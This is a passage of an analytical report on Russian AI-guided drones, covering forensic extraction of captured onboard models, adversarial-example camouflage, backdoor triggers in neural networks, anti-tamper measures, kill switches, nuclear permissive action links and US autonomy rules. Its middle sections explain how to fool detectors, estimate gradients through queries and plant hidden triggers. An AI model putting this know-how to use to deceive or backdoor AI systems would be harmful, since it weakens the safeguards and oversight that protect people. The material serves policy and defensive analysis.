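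A downward-facing laser sensor may help with this. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons* quotes two analysts from RUSI, a British think tank, on the method. If a drone flies low and level, changes in its distance from the ground trace the slopes below, which it can match to its stored map.

The modem matters most because a pilot could fly the V2U through it. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a 2026 report by Kateryna Bondar, says that V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 had LTE modems, while those from October and November had no communication equipment. The report concludes that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat. Beskrestnov counted at least three V2Us without a modem, according to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*. However, in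 February 2026 he showed a V2U with a new Chinese modem. Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* says this modem can relay signals from drone to drone and allows real-time control. Russia evidently builds V2Us both with and without a link, so it is wrong to say that all V2Us lack an operator.

| Claim about the V2U | Evidence from hardware | Evidence from behaviour |
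|---|---|---|
| It navigates without satellites | Camera, laser sensor and a large drive for images | Flights through areas with heavy jamming |
| Nobody controls it in flight | No modem in the late 2025 drones, but modems in earlier and later ones | Little, since an observer on the ground cannot see who is in control |
| It selects its own targets | A computer powerful enough to run a recognition model | Attacks on groups of vehicles and people |
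| Several drones act as a group | Different colours painted on the wings | Groups of six or seven that fly in formation and circle before attacking |

The hardware is good evidence of a V2U's capabilities, but it does not show what any one drone did. A Jetson can run many kinds of software. When HUR found a Jetson in a new Russian cruise missile, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) said only that it "may indicate" the use of AI. A drone without a modem cannot have a remote pilot, but it could still be flying to a point that its crew chose before launch.

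The best-known behavioural evidence that V2Us choose their own targets is an attack by seven of them on the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. According to Beskrestnov, the drones detected vehicles outside a parcel office and people at a market, formed a circle and dived. CSIS treats this as a group of drones selecting targets autonomously. But the V2Us that analysts recovered that summer still had modems, so a pilot may have seen the vehicles and redirected the drones. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, was still sceptical in June 2025, when its *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* said that drones with machine vision could not independently distinguish targets.

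The evidence for group flight is even weaker. HUR did not address it. CSIS suggests that the drones recognize each other by the colours on their wings, but calls this an inference. Drones launched one after another on the same route would also arrive together, though this would not explain the circling.

### The module from Zaporizhzhia

The most specific claim about the contents of a Russian AI drone concerns the Molniya, which Russia builds from foam and plywood and which initially cost about $300. CSIS reports that the ordinary version has only terminal guidance, which follows a contrasting shape that the operator selects. It does not sort objects into categories, so anyone who captured one would find no list of targets inside.

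On 6 July 2026, a different sort of Molniya killed three people at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that the drone's operators had programmed it to fly to the station. Once there, it selected its exact target, most likely propane tanks, but hit a wall. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that its Nvidia module was unencrypted, so they were able to see the terrain images it used to navigate and examine code that showed which kinds of target it had learned to recognize.

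Later accounts of the unencrypted module, such as Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026), draw on Kramer's article, so the claim rests on what officials of a country at war said about files they have not published. Reporters photographed the modules inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that they were Jetson Orins, which supports the account of the hardware but not of the code.

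Even so, this is better evidence of autonomy than the attack on Velykyi Burluk. The drones had no antennas, and Meduza notes that none of the roughly six in the group was transmitting, which makes a remote pilot very unlikely. If the officials described the code correctly, it shows that the drone chose what to hit.

### From wreck to working model

Ukraine has not published its procedure for examining a captured model, but the main steps follow from how such drones store their software. Once sappers have made the warhead safe, engineers copy the whole drive before they switch anything on, because a running computer may change its own files. If the crash has ruined the circuit board, they can sometimes unsolder the memory chips and read them directly. If the data is encrypted, they cannot use it unless they find the key.

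The terrain images are the easiest files to interpret. At half a metre per pixel and three bytes per pixel, a square kilometre takes up 12 megabytes uncompressed, so a strip two kilometres wide and 60 long would need about 1.4 gigabytes. If the drive holds only such a strip, it shows the drone's route and roughly where the crew launched it. But a V2U's 128 gigabytes could hold more than 10,000 square kilometres, roughly the area within 58 kilometres of the launch site. A careful crew could load images of that whole area, which would reveal almost nothing about the route.

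CSIS says the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, an object detector that anyone can download. The two smallest standard versions of YOLOv5 have only about two million and seven million weights. For each image, the detector proposes thousands of boxes and scores how likely each is to contain an object of a given category. CSIS also says that the V2U recognizes objects by contrast, shape and motion rather than by category. That is hard to reconcile with YOLOv5, which assigns categories and analyses one image at a time. Reading the weights and the surrounding code from a captured drone would show how it actually recognizes objects.

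The code can be as useful as the weights. It normally contains the threshold, the score above which the drone treats a detection as real. If a camouflage net lowers a truck's score from 0.8 to 0.4, it hides the truck from a drone with a threshold of 0.5 but not from one with a threshold of 0.25. The code may also contain the order in which the drone prefers targets, and what it does when it finds none. Sometimes it also reveals plans; CSIS, for example, reports that software from recovered V2Us suggested that Russia was developing a cargo version.

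The engineers can then run the model on their own Jetson, which costs a few hundred dollars. They photograph their own vehicles from the air and record which ones the model detects. A hundred separate photographs of each vehicle would give a detection rate accurate to within about ten percentage points, enough to tell a good camouflage net from a poor one. Developers often convert a model into a form that runs faster on Nvidia's chips. The converted file is still easy to test on the same type of module, but recovering weights that engineers can retrain takes more work.

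Such tests could also show whether an attack on civilians was a mistake. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* explains that armoured vehicles and howitzers are fairly easy for a drone to recognize because little else looks like them. Both armies also travel in civilian vehicles, which a camera can't easily tell from vehicles carrying civilians. The Long War Journal suggests that in the Velykyi Burluk attack, either the model confused civilian with military targets or its programmers had set it to attack civilian vehicles. If the list of categories includes ordinary cars and the code permits attacks on them, the second explanation is right.

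The law of war generally lets a captor reuse the model too, but Ukraine would gain little from doing so. YOLOv5 is free, and Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reports that Ukraine already retrains public models on its own combat data. The Russian weights add only what the model learned from Russia's training images. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that the drone in Zaporizhzhia had trained in virtual reality. If so, its weights may reflect little combat data. Ukraine would gain more from using the model to test camouflage.

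### What the weights add

A captor with the weights can do more than try out nets. It can calculate how to fool the model. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, in exactly the way that makes the model go wrong. Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues at Google published a simple recipe in 2014:

*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*E*)

Here *x* is the original image and *E* is the model's error. The gradient ∇ₓ*E* shows whether raising each number in the image would increase or reduce the error. The method changes each number by a small amount *ε* in the direction that increases the error. In its best-known example, a change too faint to see made the model classify a panda as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence.

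Such faint changes work because an image contains so many numbers. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels, the usual size for YOLOv5, has *n* = 1,228,800 of them. If each small change raises the error by *a* on average, together they raise it by *na*. Random noise of the same strength raises the error in some places and lowers it in others, so its typical effect is closer to √*n* · *a*, about 1,100 times smaller. This is why a detector that copes well with a dirty lens can still fail on a carefully calculated pattern.

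If the weights are encrypted but the drone's computer still works, the captor can show it pictures and record its outputs, which is called query access. This is enough for testing nets, but it is a poor way to find the gradient, because the captor has to nudge each number in the image up and down and compare the scores. That takes almost 2.5 million queries for one image, or 23 hours at 30 images a second. With the weights, a computer can calculate the gradient in a fraction of a second. If the captor can see only which way the drone turns, and not the scores, most nudges will make no visible difference.

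The captor can reduce the number of queries by estimating the gradient from random changes to many pixels at once, or by training a substitute model on the drone's outputs and attacking that instead. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues tried the second method on a commercial service that they had trained to read handwritten digits. After a few thousand queries, the service misclassified more than 80 per cent of their altered images. Recognizing a tank from the air is much harder than reading digits, but if the V2U does run YOLOv5, Ukrainian engineers could design patterns against the public version before capturing a drone, then test them on a captured one.

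### From the laboratory to the battlefield

An army can't alter individual pixels in an enemy drone's camera, so it has to paint or print its deceptive pattern on a real object. The pattern has to keep working as the drone approaches, so researchers simulate many angles, distances and lighting conditions and look for a pattern that works on average across them. In 2017 Anish Athalye and colleagues used this method to make a 3D-printed turtle that an image-recognition model classified as a rifle from most angles.

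Tests on road signs have produced more mixed results. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier misread the sign in 85 per cent of the frames, but it only had to name the sign, not find it in a wider scene. Jiajun Lu and colleagues found that standard detectors still recognized altered stop signs from most distances and angles. Eykholt's group then designed patterns specifically to fool a detector, an earlier version of YOLO, which missed the sign in roughly 60 to 75 per cent of frames outdoors.

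In the closest test to a drone attack, Andrew Du and colleagues at the University of Adelaide placed printed patterns on and around parked cars and photographed them from above. The patterns made a detector much less likely to find the cars. But the team designed them for a model it had full access to, and the test didn't show whether they would still work when covered in mud.

Distance is another difficulty. Take a camera with a 90-degree field of view and a detector that works on images 640 pixels wide. From 500 metres, each pixel covers about 1.6 metres, so a seven-metre tank is four or five pixels long and no painted detail is visible. From 100 metres the tank is 22 pixels long. A V2U at its cruising speed of 60 kilometres an hour covers those last 100 metres in six seconds. The pattern therefore has to consist of large blocks of colour, and it has to work within a few seconds. (Large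 blocks of colour may also make the tank easier for a human pilot to spot.)

No public evidence shows that a pattern calculated to fool a drone's model has ever saved a vehicle in combat. Nets, screens and decoys also work against people, and an army can use a captured model to test which of them work against the drone's AI. Covering the propane tanks, for example, might be enough to protect a petrol station.

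### How quickly the knowledge goes out of date

Retraining a small detector on a few thousand new images takes hours on a good graphics card. Painting or covering an army's vehicles takes much longer. Suppose that a captor needs *C* days to turn a captured model into a countermeasure that is ready for use, and that the owner replaces the model every *U* days. If the captor gets hold of each new version on its first day, the countermeasure is up to date for a share of the time equal to

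1 − *C*/*U*

and never if *C* is greater than *U*. With ten days of work and monthly updates, it is up to date two thirds of the time. With weekly updates, the captor never catches up.

Russia has at least designed a system for fast updates, Mushtra-E, which CSIS says automates the whole cycle of collecting a drone's images, retraining its model on them and loading the new version. One configuration is for units in the field. But its maker, Kronshtadt, has a record of promising more than it delivers, and industry observers thought in 2025 that it was heading for bankruptcy. The V2U's hardware is better evidence of how fast Russia actually updates its drones, and it changed visibly every few months. Russia removed the modem between July and October 2025 and had added a new type of modem by the following February. The software may change much faster, but nobody outside Russia has published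 two versions to compare.

A countermeasure designed against an older model may still work on a newer one, since closely related models often share weaknesses. A captured route is of little use the day after the attack, but the choice of camera and the list of target categories may stay the same for a year. Frequent updates also carry a risk for the owner, because a model retrained to detect targets through a new net may get worse at recognizing something else, and a weekly schedule leaves little time to test for this.

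### Keep the model on board or on a server

An owner could avoid most of this by keeping the model on a distant server, so that a wreck contains only a camera and a radio. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a 2026 paper from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, explains that the drone would then have to send its images away and wait for instructions over a link that an enemy can jam or exploit. A small onboard model keeps working when the link is jammed, but it can do less than a large remote one, and a captor can take it.

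A Jetson Orin with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold at most eight billion weights at two bytes each, less than a hundredth of the number in a trillion-weight model. Response time is also a problem, because a V2U flies 17 metres for every second it waits for an answer. That distance matters a great deal in a dive, though hardly at all while the drone is following a river.

GovAI therefore expects armies to combine remote and onboard models. The most sophisticated autonomy will probably appear first on remote computers and a few large, expensive drones, while mass-produced drones carry simpler models. A drone could also use the remote model while it has a signal and its own small model when it doesn't. A captor would get the small model, the radio and any keys the drone used to reach the server, but not the remote model.

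The AI on captured drones will probably become more capable. GovAI estimates that systems as capable as today's frontier AI will fit on most drones in one to three years at the earliest, although they may still be too slow to fly a drone well. It warns that the leading American AI companies may not allow their models on drones in combat zones, because an enemy could steal the weights. Anyone can already download an open-weight model, so an enemy that captures a drone running one gains only the army's additional training. But GovAI says that the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the United States might have to choose between a Chinese model and a weaker American one.

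### Sabotaged prizes

Russia can capture AI drones too, since Ukraine has been testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets. Russian engineers have reason to be careful with them. In April 2025 Forbes covered a Russian social media video claiming that some captured Ukrainian drones carried malware. According to the video, some of it burned out the USB port or stopped engineers from loading new software, and some could take over a drone that Russian troops had repaired for their own use or reveal where its pilot was.

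A video of unclear origin is weak evidence of malware, but the idea is technically sound. A common format for storing model weights can also contain commands that run when someone opens the file. Examining everything on offline computers protects the network but slows the work, so even a false rumour of malware may be worth spreading.

Isolation does not help against a fault in the model itself. In 2017 Tianyu Gu and colleagues at New York University trained a model to read American road signs correctly but to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it carried a small sticker. Ordinary tests do not reveal this hidden trigger, because the model works normally without the sticker. The team then retrained the model on Swedish signs, much as a captor might retrain a captured model. The trigger still partly worked, and stickers lowered the new model's accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

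An army could use the same trick to make its drones ignore any vehicle with a certain mark. If the enemy captured the model and used it in its own drones, those drones would ignore the marked vehicles too. The enemy might search for the trigger and not find it. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions in cryptography, that the builder of a model can plant a trigger that no practical amount of querying will uncover. For some simple kinds of model, even someone with all the weights could not find it.

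Planting a hidden trigger, a mark that makes the model ignore whatever carries it, is a considerable risk for the model's owner. The owner's own drones ignore the mark too, so an enemy that learns of it, perhaps from a spy or a prisoner, can paint it on every tank. This may be one reason no public report describes a captured military model with a hidden trigger. Triggers are also much less of a threat to a captor that only tests its camouflage on the model than to one that installs the model in its own weapons. Ukraine has little reason to install a captured model, because YOLOv5 is free to download.

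## Locks and self-destruction: from nuclear weapons to autonomous drones

A weapon's owner can also fit it with a lock so that anyone who captures it cannot use it. The United States did this in the early 1960s with the nuclear weapons it kept in Europe. Those weapons ran no AI, but they had a strategic value that few captured drones have had, because a single stolen bomb could have changed what threats its new owner could make. Any lock that can stop a thief can also stop the owner, a problem that the engineers who locked those weapons faced and that designers of autonomous drones now share.

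### American bombs on allied bases

By the early 1960s the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons in Western Europe, many of them meant for delivery by allied aircraft and missiles. American soldiers were supposed to keep custody of the weapons until the president released them, but security was sometimes weak. In late 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Agnew later recalled seeing allied fighter-bombers on a runway, loaded with American bombs and guarded by a single young American soldier with a rifle and eight rounds of ammunition.

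An allied government or a rebellious officer might have seized such a bomb. Soviet forces might have overrun its position, or a commander who expected to be overrun might have fired it without orders. According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), which reprints summaries from the National Security Archive, the committee wanted the front-line weapons moved further back to reduce the risk of a commander firing them without orders. The committee also asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of bombs already on allied aircraft.

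The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy traced the coded lock to 1960, when it asked Agnew and another weapons scientist, John Foster, to look into the idea. The committee supported the locks but worried about fitting them to every weapon before anyone had experience of using them. The first funding request was for $23.3 million. President Kennedy decided to buy the locks on 6 June 1962. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) commits the government to buying them for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American forces, so Kennedy evidently did not see allies as the only danger. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the project top priority.

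A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization. War on the Rocks explains that the warhead will not arm until someone enters the correct code. The crew does not normally hold the code and has to receive it from higher command. The first links used short number codes. Later ones use up to 12 digits and lock after a few wrong entries, after which only specialists can restore the weapon. The lock sits deep inside the weapon, so a thief who tries to bypass it will probably break something essential. Some weapons also have a disablement function that lets guards who are about to lose a weapon ruin its vital parts without causing a nuclear explosion.

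A permissive action link mainly gives the owner of a stolen weapon time to recover it. The thief can still keep the plutonium or study the design. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, the authorities cut the power to Incirlik air base, where the United States reportedly kept about 50 nuclear bombs, and arrested the base's Turkish commander. Nobody is known to have touched the bombs. If someone had taken one, they would have needed specialists and a workshop to get past the lock, which would have given the Americans a chance to get it back.

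### Always and never

Political scientist Peter Feaver coined the term "always/never dilemma" for the problem these locks create. In War on the Rocks' summary, the weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never without such an order.

Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose that a thief guesses codes at random, that the proper crew mistypes one entry in 20, and that there is a 2 per cent chance in war that the code never reaches the crew. If the lock has *d* digits and allows *k* attempts, the thief succeeds with probability *k*/10ᵈ. The lock stops the proper crew with probability

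0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05ᵏ

| Lock | Chance that a thief opens it | Chance that it blocks a valid order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Four digits, unlimited attempts | 100%, within 28 hours at one try every ten seconds | 2.0% |
| Four digits, ten attempts | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Six digits, three attempts | 0.0003% | 2.0% |
| Six digits, one attempt | 0.0001% | 6.9% |

Limiting the number of code attempts gives a great deal of protection with almost no loss of reliability, unless the limit is so strict that a single typing error disables the weapon. Cutting the limit from three attempts to one barely reduces a thief's chance of success but makes the weapon fail more than three times as often. The 2 per cent risk of failure that comes from needing a code at all is harder to remove, and an enemy who attacks the communications can raise it to 20 or 50 per cent without going near the weapon. The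 Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* similarly argues that weapons with many safeguards and no connection to their commanders are more likely to be lost or out of action in a crisis.

People responsible for ensuring that a weapon always works when ordered may try to bypass its lock. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman nuclear missiles, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had kept their unlocking code set to eight zeros until 1977, so that a missing code could never delay a launch. The Air Force denied this. Another way around the lock is pre-delegation, in which a president gives commanders permission in advance in case nobody can reach the president later. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* describes how President Eisenhower did this for nuclear weapons, and considers whether defenders against fast cyberattacks need something similar. The owner of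 an autonomous weapon delegates even more, authorizing a machine to attack before knowing exactly what it will encounter.

Feaver (2017) told a Senate committee that there is "no single optimal solution" and that the right balance depends on the strategic situation. For a cheap attack drone, the balance should lean heavily towards "never". If the drone fails to start, its owner loses one drone, but if the enemy can read it, the model in all the others may be exposed. For a system that protects a ship from missiles, hundreds of people could die if a lock fails once at the wrong moment.

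### The Reaper and the Okhotnik

On 14 March 2023, two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone that a remote crew flies by satellite, over the Black Sea. According to U.S. Air Forces Europe - Air Forces Africa's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023), the fighters dumped fuel on the drone several times before one struck its propeller. The crew had to bring the drone down in the sea. Russia denied that its aircraft had touched it.

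According to European Security & Defence, two American officials told CNN that the operators had remotely wiped the drone's sensitive software as it descended. White House spokesman John Kirby said the Russians' ability to get useful intelligence from the wreck would be "highly minimised". Russia probably recovered some of the wreck. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *CNN* (2023) cites a Crimean news outlet whose source, described as close to the Russian defence ministry, said debris had been raised from 900 metres near Sevastopol. That is shallower than the 4,000 to 5,000 feet, or roughly 1,200 to 1,500 metres, given by General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Neither side has published a list of what the Russians found.

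Unnamed officials had an obvious reason to say that the secrets were safe, but the claim is believable. The crew still had a working link and knew that the drone was going down. They also did not need much time if the data was encrypted. Overwriting a 128-gigabyte drive at 500 megabytes a second takes more than four minutes, whereas erasing the 32-byte key that unlocks it takes a tiny fraction of a second. This deliberate erasure of keys, software or data is known as zeroization. The crew of the RQ-170 in 2011 had lost contact with their drone, so they could not have sent such a command. (The Reaper's airframe was no great secret by 2023, since Houthi forces in Yemen had already shot several down.)

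Russia tried to keep a lost drone out of Ukrainian hands by destroying it. The drone, a large experimental stealth combat aircraft called the S-70 Okhotnik, came down near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine on 5 October 2024. Kyiv Post, citing intercepted Russian radio traffic, reports that the drone malfunctioned and that the pilot of an escorting Su-57 fighter could not regain control. The pilot was ordered to shoot it down as it was about to enter Ukrainian-controlled airspace. Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, noted, however, that video of the incident did not clearly show what type of aircraft had fired. Kasapoglu, in *Ukraine Military Situation Report*, puts the incident a day later and over the nearby town of Chasiv Yar, but agrees on Russia's motive.

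It failed, and the wreck fell on the Ukrainian side of the front in large pieces. Russia then reportedly fired an Iskander ballistic missile at the crash site, but The Independent says videos suggest Ukrainian soldiers had already removed key components. EurAsian Times' *Russia's 1st "Stealth" Aircraft Shot Down* reports that investigators found the remains of a guided glide bomb, which suggests the drone was on a combat mission or at least an armed trial. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine finds US, German, Swiss parts in Russian new stealth drone Okhotnik* values the aircraft at $15 million and lists electronics from Analog Devices, Texas Instruments and Infineon among its parts.

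In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Russia Shot Down Its Own S-70 Drone Over Ukraine*, a former Pentagon official said the wreckage could give "tremendous insight" into Russian stealth and drone technology. But the official saw no obvious sign of advanced stealth materials in the photographs and said a laboratory would have to test them. The official also speculated that the wreck might show whether Iran or Russia had reverse-engineered parts of the captured RQ-170. No test results or details of the drone's software are public, so it is not publicly known whether Ukraine obtained an AI model from it.

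The two losses suggest that an owner should erase a drone's memory before trying to blow it up. An air-to-air missile breaks an aircraft's wings and engine, but a memory chip the size of a fingernail can easily survive the fall. Erasing the memory doesn't hide the airframe, though, which may be the bigger secret on a stealth drone. The Reaper's owner also had an advantage over the S-70's because the Reaper went down in deep water.

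### Locking up a model

Anti-tamper measures are design features that prevent or delay the extraction of technology from a captured system. Ukrainian officials said the module from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was unencrypted, so its builders had skipped even the simplest of these measures. An army that wanted to protect an onboard model could combine several measures.

| Measure | What defeats it | What it costs in reliability |
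|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the weights | Finding the key, or reading the memory of a running drone | A slower start, and a dead drone if the key is damaged |
| Keeping the key in a protected chip | A flaw in the chip, or laboratory equipment that measures its power use | The chip may mistake cold or a hard landing for tampering |
| Supplying the key for one mission only | Capturing the drone while it is still running, or stealing keys from the unit | A unit that loses contact with its headquarters cannot launch |
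| Zeroization | Cutting the power or blocking the command before erasure begins | False alarms erase working drones |
| Self-destruction | A charge that fails, or a memory chip that survives | Danger to crews, ships and bystanders |
| Splitting the model between drone and base | Seizing the base, or training a replacement for the missing part | The drone loses its model when the link fails |

Encryption protects a model well while the drone is switched off. But the drone's computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a readable copy may stay in its memory for the whole flight. In 2008 Alex Halderman and colleagues at Princeton University showed that ordinary memory chips keep their contents for seconds after losing power, and for minutes if cooled, long enough to recover encryption keys. A captor who reaches a drone with a live battery has even more time. If the drone still works,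 the captor can also test camouflage on it without decrypting anything.

A protected chip improves on this by storing the key and doing the decryption internally, so the key never leaves the chip. But the chip itself may have flaws. In 2018 Kate Temkin and other hackers published a flaw in the permanent start-up code of Nvidia's Tegra X1, a chip used in the Nintendo Switch games console and in early Jetson computers. No software update could repair the chips already sold. The newer Jetson Orin does not have this flaw, but if an army built a hundred thousand drones around one commercial chip, a similar flaw could leave all of them vulnerable.

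The closest drone equivalent to a permissive action link is a key that works for a single mission. The crew loads it just before launch into memory that loses its contents without power, so anyone who steals drones from a warehouse gets only encrypted files. The difficulty is distributing the keys. If an army launches 9,000 drones a day, as Ukraine does, and one key in 200 fails to load, 45 drones stay on the ground each day. Jamming and bad weather bring down far more than that, but the problem would be much bigger if the enemy disrupted the whole key system at once.

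The trigger for zeroization can be a command from the operator, a hard impact, an opened case, too many hours without contact, or a position outside the permitted area. An enemy can exploit some of these triggers. False satellite signals could cause a drone over friendly territory to miscalculate its position and erase itself, or prevent a captured drone from erasing itself by making its position appear to be inside the permitted area. A person can judge better when to erase the data, but only with enough time and training. In April 2001 an American EP-3 spy plane with 24 people on board landed on China's Hainan island after a collision with a Chinese fighter. Its crew smashed equipment and threw some of it out of the aircraft, but a later American review found that they had barely trained for this and that a good deal of secret material survived.

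Mass-produced drones have a weakness that nuclear locks do not, even when zeroization is reliable. Every drone carries the same model, so a captor needs only one that fails to erase itself. If each drone erases itself correctly with probability *r*, the chance that all *n* captured drones do so is *rⁿ*. With *r* at 99 per cent and a hundred captured drones, that chance is only 37 per cent, so the captor will more likely than not get a readable copy. Giving each drone a different key does not help, because the decrypted weights are identical.

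Self-destruction has the same problem of numbers and is more dangerous. An attack drone's warhead usually destroys much of the computer if it detonates. A surveillance drone would need an extra charge, and storing hundreds of these below deck would endanger a ship's crew. International rules on booby traps also restrict devices meant to kill whoever picks up an apparently harmless object. A small charge placed directly on the memory chip would avoid most of these problems, but it could fail to detonate.

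A model can be split so that a captured drone doesn't contain all of it. The drone runs the first layers and sends the results to a base, which runs the rest. The drone then depends on a radio link again, and the split may not save much traffic compared with sending the image itself. In a small version of YOLOv5, the detector that the Russian V2U reportedly uses, the first layer turns an image of 1.2 million numbers into 3.3 million. Splitting the model at a later layer reduces the traffic but leaves more of the weights on the drone. A captor with enough labelled images could also use the captured layers as a starting point and train the missing ones.

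These measures can be useful even if a captor eventually defeats them. If the owner updates its model monthly, delaying a captor's countermeasure from ten days to 25 cuts the share of time that the countermeasure is up to date from two thirds to one sixth. The measures make most sense for a drone with a valuable model that its owner updates often, and may not be worth the trouble for an attritable drone that runs a public model.

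### Kill switches

A kill switch lets an owner disable a machine remotely. In 2022 Russian troops took nearly $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. When some of the machines reached Chechnya, about 1,100 kilometres away by road, the thieves found them remotely locked. A drone with a working receiver could have the same protection, but its captor can keep the signal from reaching it by removing the antenna or putting the drone in a metal-lined room. A captor can also try to bypass the lock, and the thieves in Chechnya were reportedly looking for someone who could do so.

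Attackers can also target the switch itself. An hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers broke into the management network of Viasat, an American satellite company whose service the Ukrainian military used. They sent what the company later described as legitimate management commands, which overwrote data in tens of thousands of modems and knocked them offline. The modems accepted the commands because they came through the owner's own channel. An enemy who did this to a fleet of drones could disable them far faster than it could shoot them down.

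If each drone has its own key, an intruder who steals one key can disable only one drone. But the owner has to store all the keys somewhere, and a commander will want a way to use them all at once to stop a whole fleet quickly. Requiring two people to approve a fleet-wide command raises the always/never dilemma again, because it makes theft harder but also slows an emergency stop.

Designers also have to decide what a drone should do when it loses contact with its operator. A reconnaissance drone can reasonably fly home. The choice is harder for an armed drone that hunts targets by itself. If it needs a regular signal to keep operating, an enemy can easily disable it by jamming that signal, but if it keeps operating until it receives a stop signal, jamming can prevent its owner from stopping it.

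The American government also worries about its suppliers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable, degrade or materially modify military AI without the government's knowledge and approval. It came a few months after a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract limits on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The memorandum does not forbid kill switches outright, so the government could hold one itself. But preventing a supplier from disabling a system takes engineering as well as contracts, because a company that can send urgent software updates can usually send one that stops the system from working.

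America's allies have the same worry about America. In March 2025, after European politicians asked whether Washington could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it had sold their countries, the Pentagon office that runs the programme said the aircraft has no kill switch. Even if that is true, the buyers depend on American software updates and spare parts, without which the aircraft would gradually become less useful.

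### What American rules require

The main U.S. rules on losing control of an autonomous weapon are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and sets conditions for the weapons' design. As War on the Rocks points out, it neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, contrary to common belief.

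A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further operator input before continuing. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The hardware and software must have anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity proportionate to the harm that an unintended attack or an intruder could cause. Weapons that use AI must also withstand spoofing and adversarial attacks, such as patterns designed to fool a model.

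The original 2012 version of the directive covered lost links for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has chosen. If such a weapon was on an uncrewed platform and lost contact, it was not allowed to select new targets. The 2023 version drops this rule and relies on the general limits on time and area, so it does not specify what a weapon must do when it loses its link. That gives designers more freedom to build drones that keep fighting through jamming, though a weapon that selects its own targets normally needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before use.

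The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, spoofing, enemy cyberattacks and infiltration of the supply chain, as well as ordinary malfunctions. It adds that minimizing failures does not mean eliminating the risk "by never engaging targets", which is the "always" half of the dilemma. It also calls for weapons that their owners can reprogram quickly to correct bad behaviour. This is sensible, but an intruder could also use a channel for rapid reprogramming.

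The Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so it is hard to judge how strictly the department applies these requirements. The directive also exempts unarmed platforms, so its anti-tamper rules don't cover a survey drone like the Dive-LD unless it carries a weapon, although other Pentagon rules may apply.

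The 2023 text may already be out of date. The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to revise the directive and ordered a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) welcomes the annual review but argues that the directive should also cover software that chooses targets and directs many drones at once. That software matters for takeover as well as accountability, because an intruder who controlled it would not need to break into the drones one by one.

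Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the haste in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians or friendly troops in an allied country, to make the ally close its bases to American forces. One convincing decoy in the wrong place might be enough, since the attacker would not need to steer the drone precisely or keep control of it. Gallego offered no evidence that anyone has tried this, but it would be easier than capturing a drone, and the victim might never be able to prove that the deaths were not an accident.

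Congress may write stricter rules into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill would require autonomous weapons to have a means of human intervention or termination, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and the final text is uncertain. The records would make mistakes easier to investigate, but if a drone stored them on board, they would also be valuable to a captor. If it had a link, the drone could send the records home and erase its own copies.

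### Nuclear weapons with nobody on board

Fear of losing control is greatest when an uncrewed machine carries a nuclear weapon. Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone about 20 metres long, built to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean and destroy a coastal target. Russian television showed a plan of it in 2015, apparently by accident, and Vladimir Putin announced in October 2025 that it had run on its reactor in a test. Public sources don't show whether a trained model steers it. A simpler autopilot could follow a planned route, but a more capable system would make it easier to evade pursuers for days.

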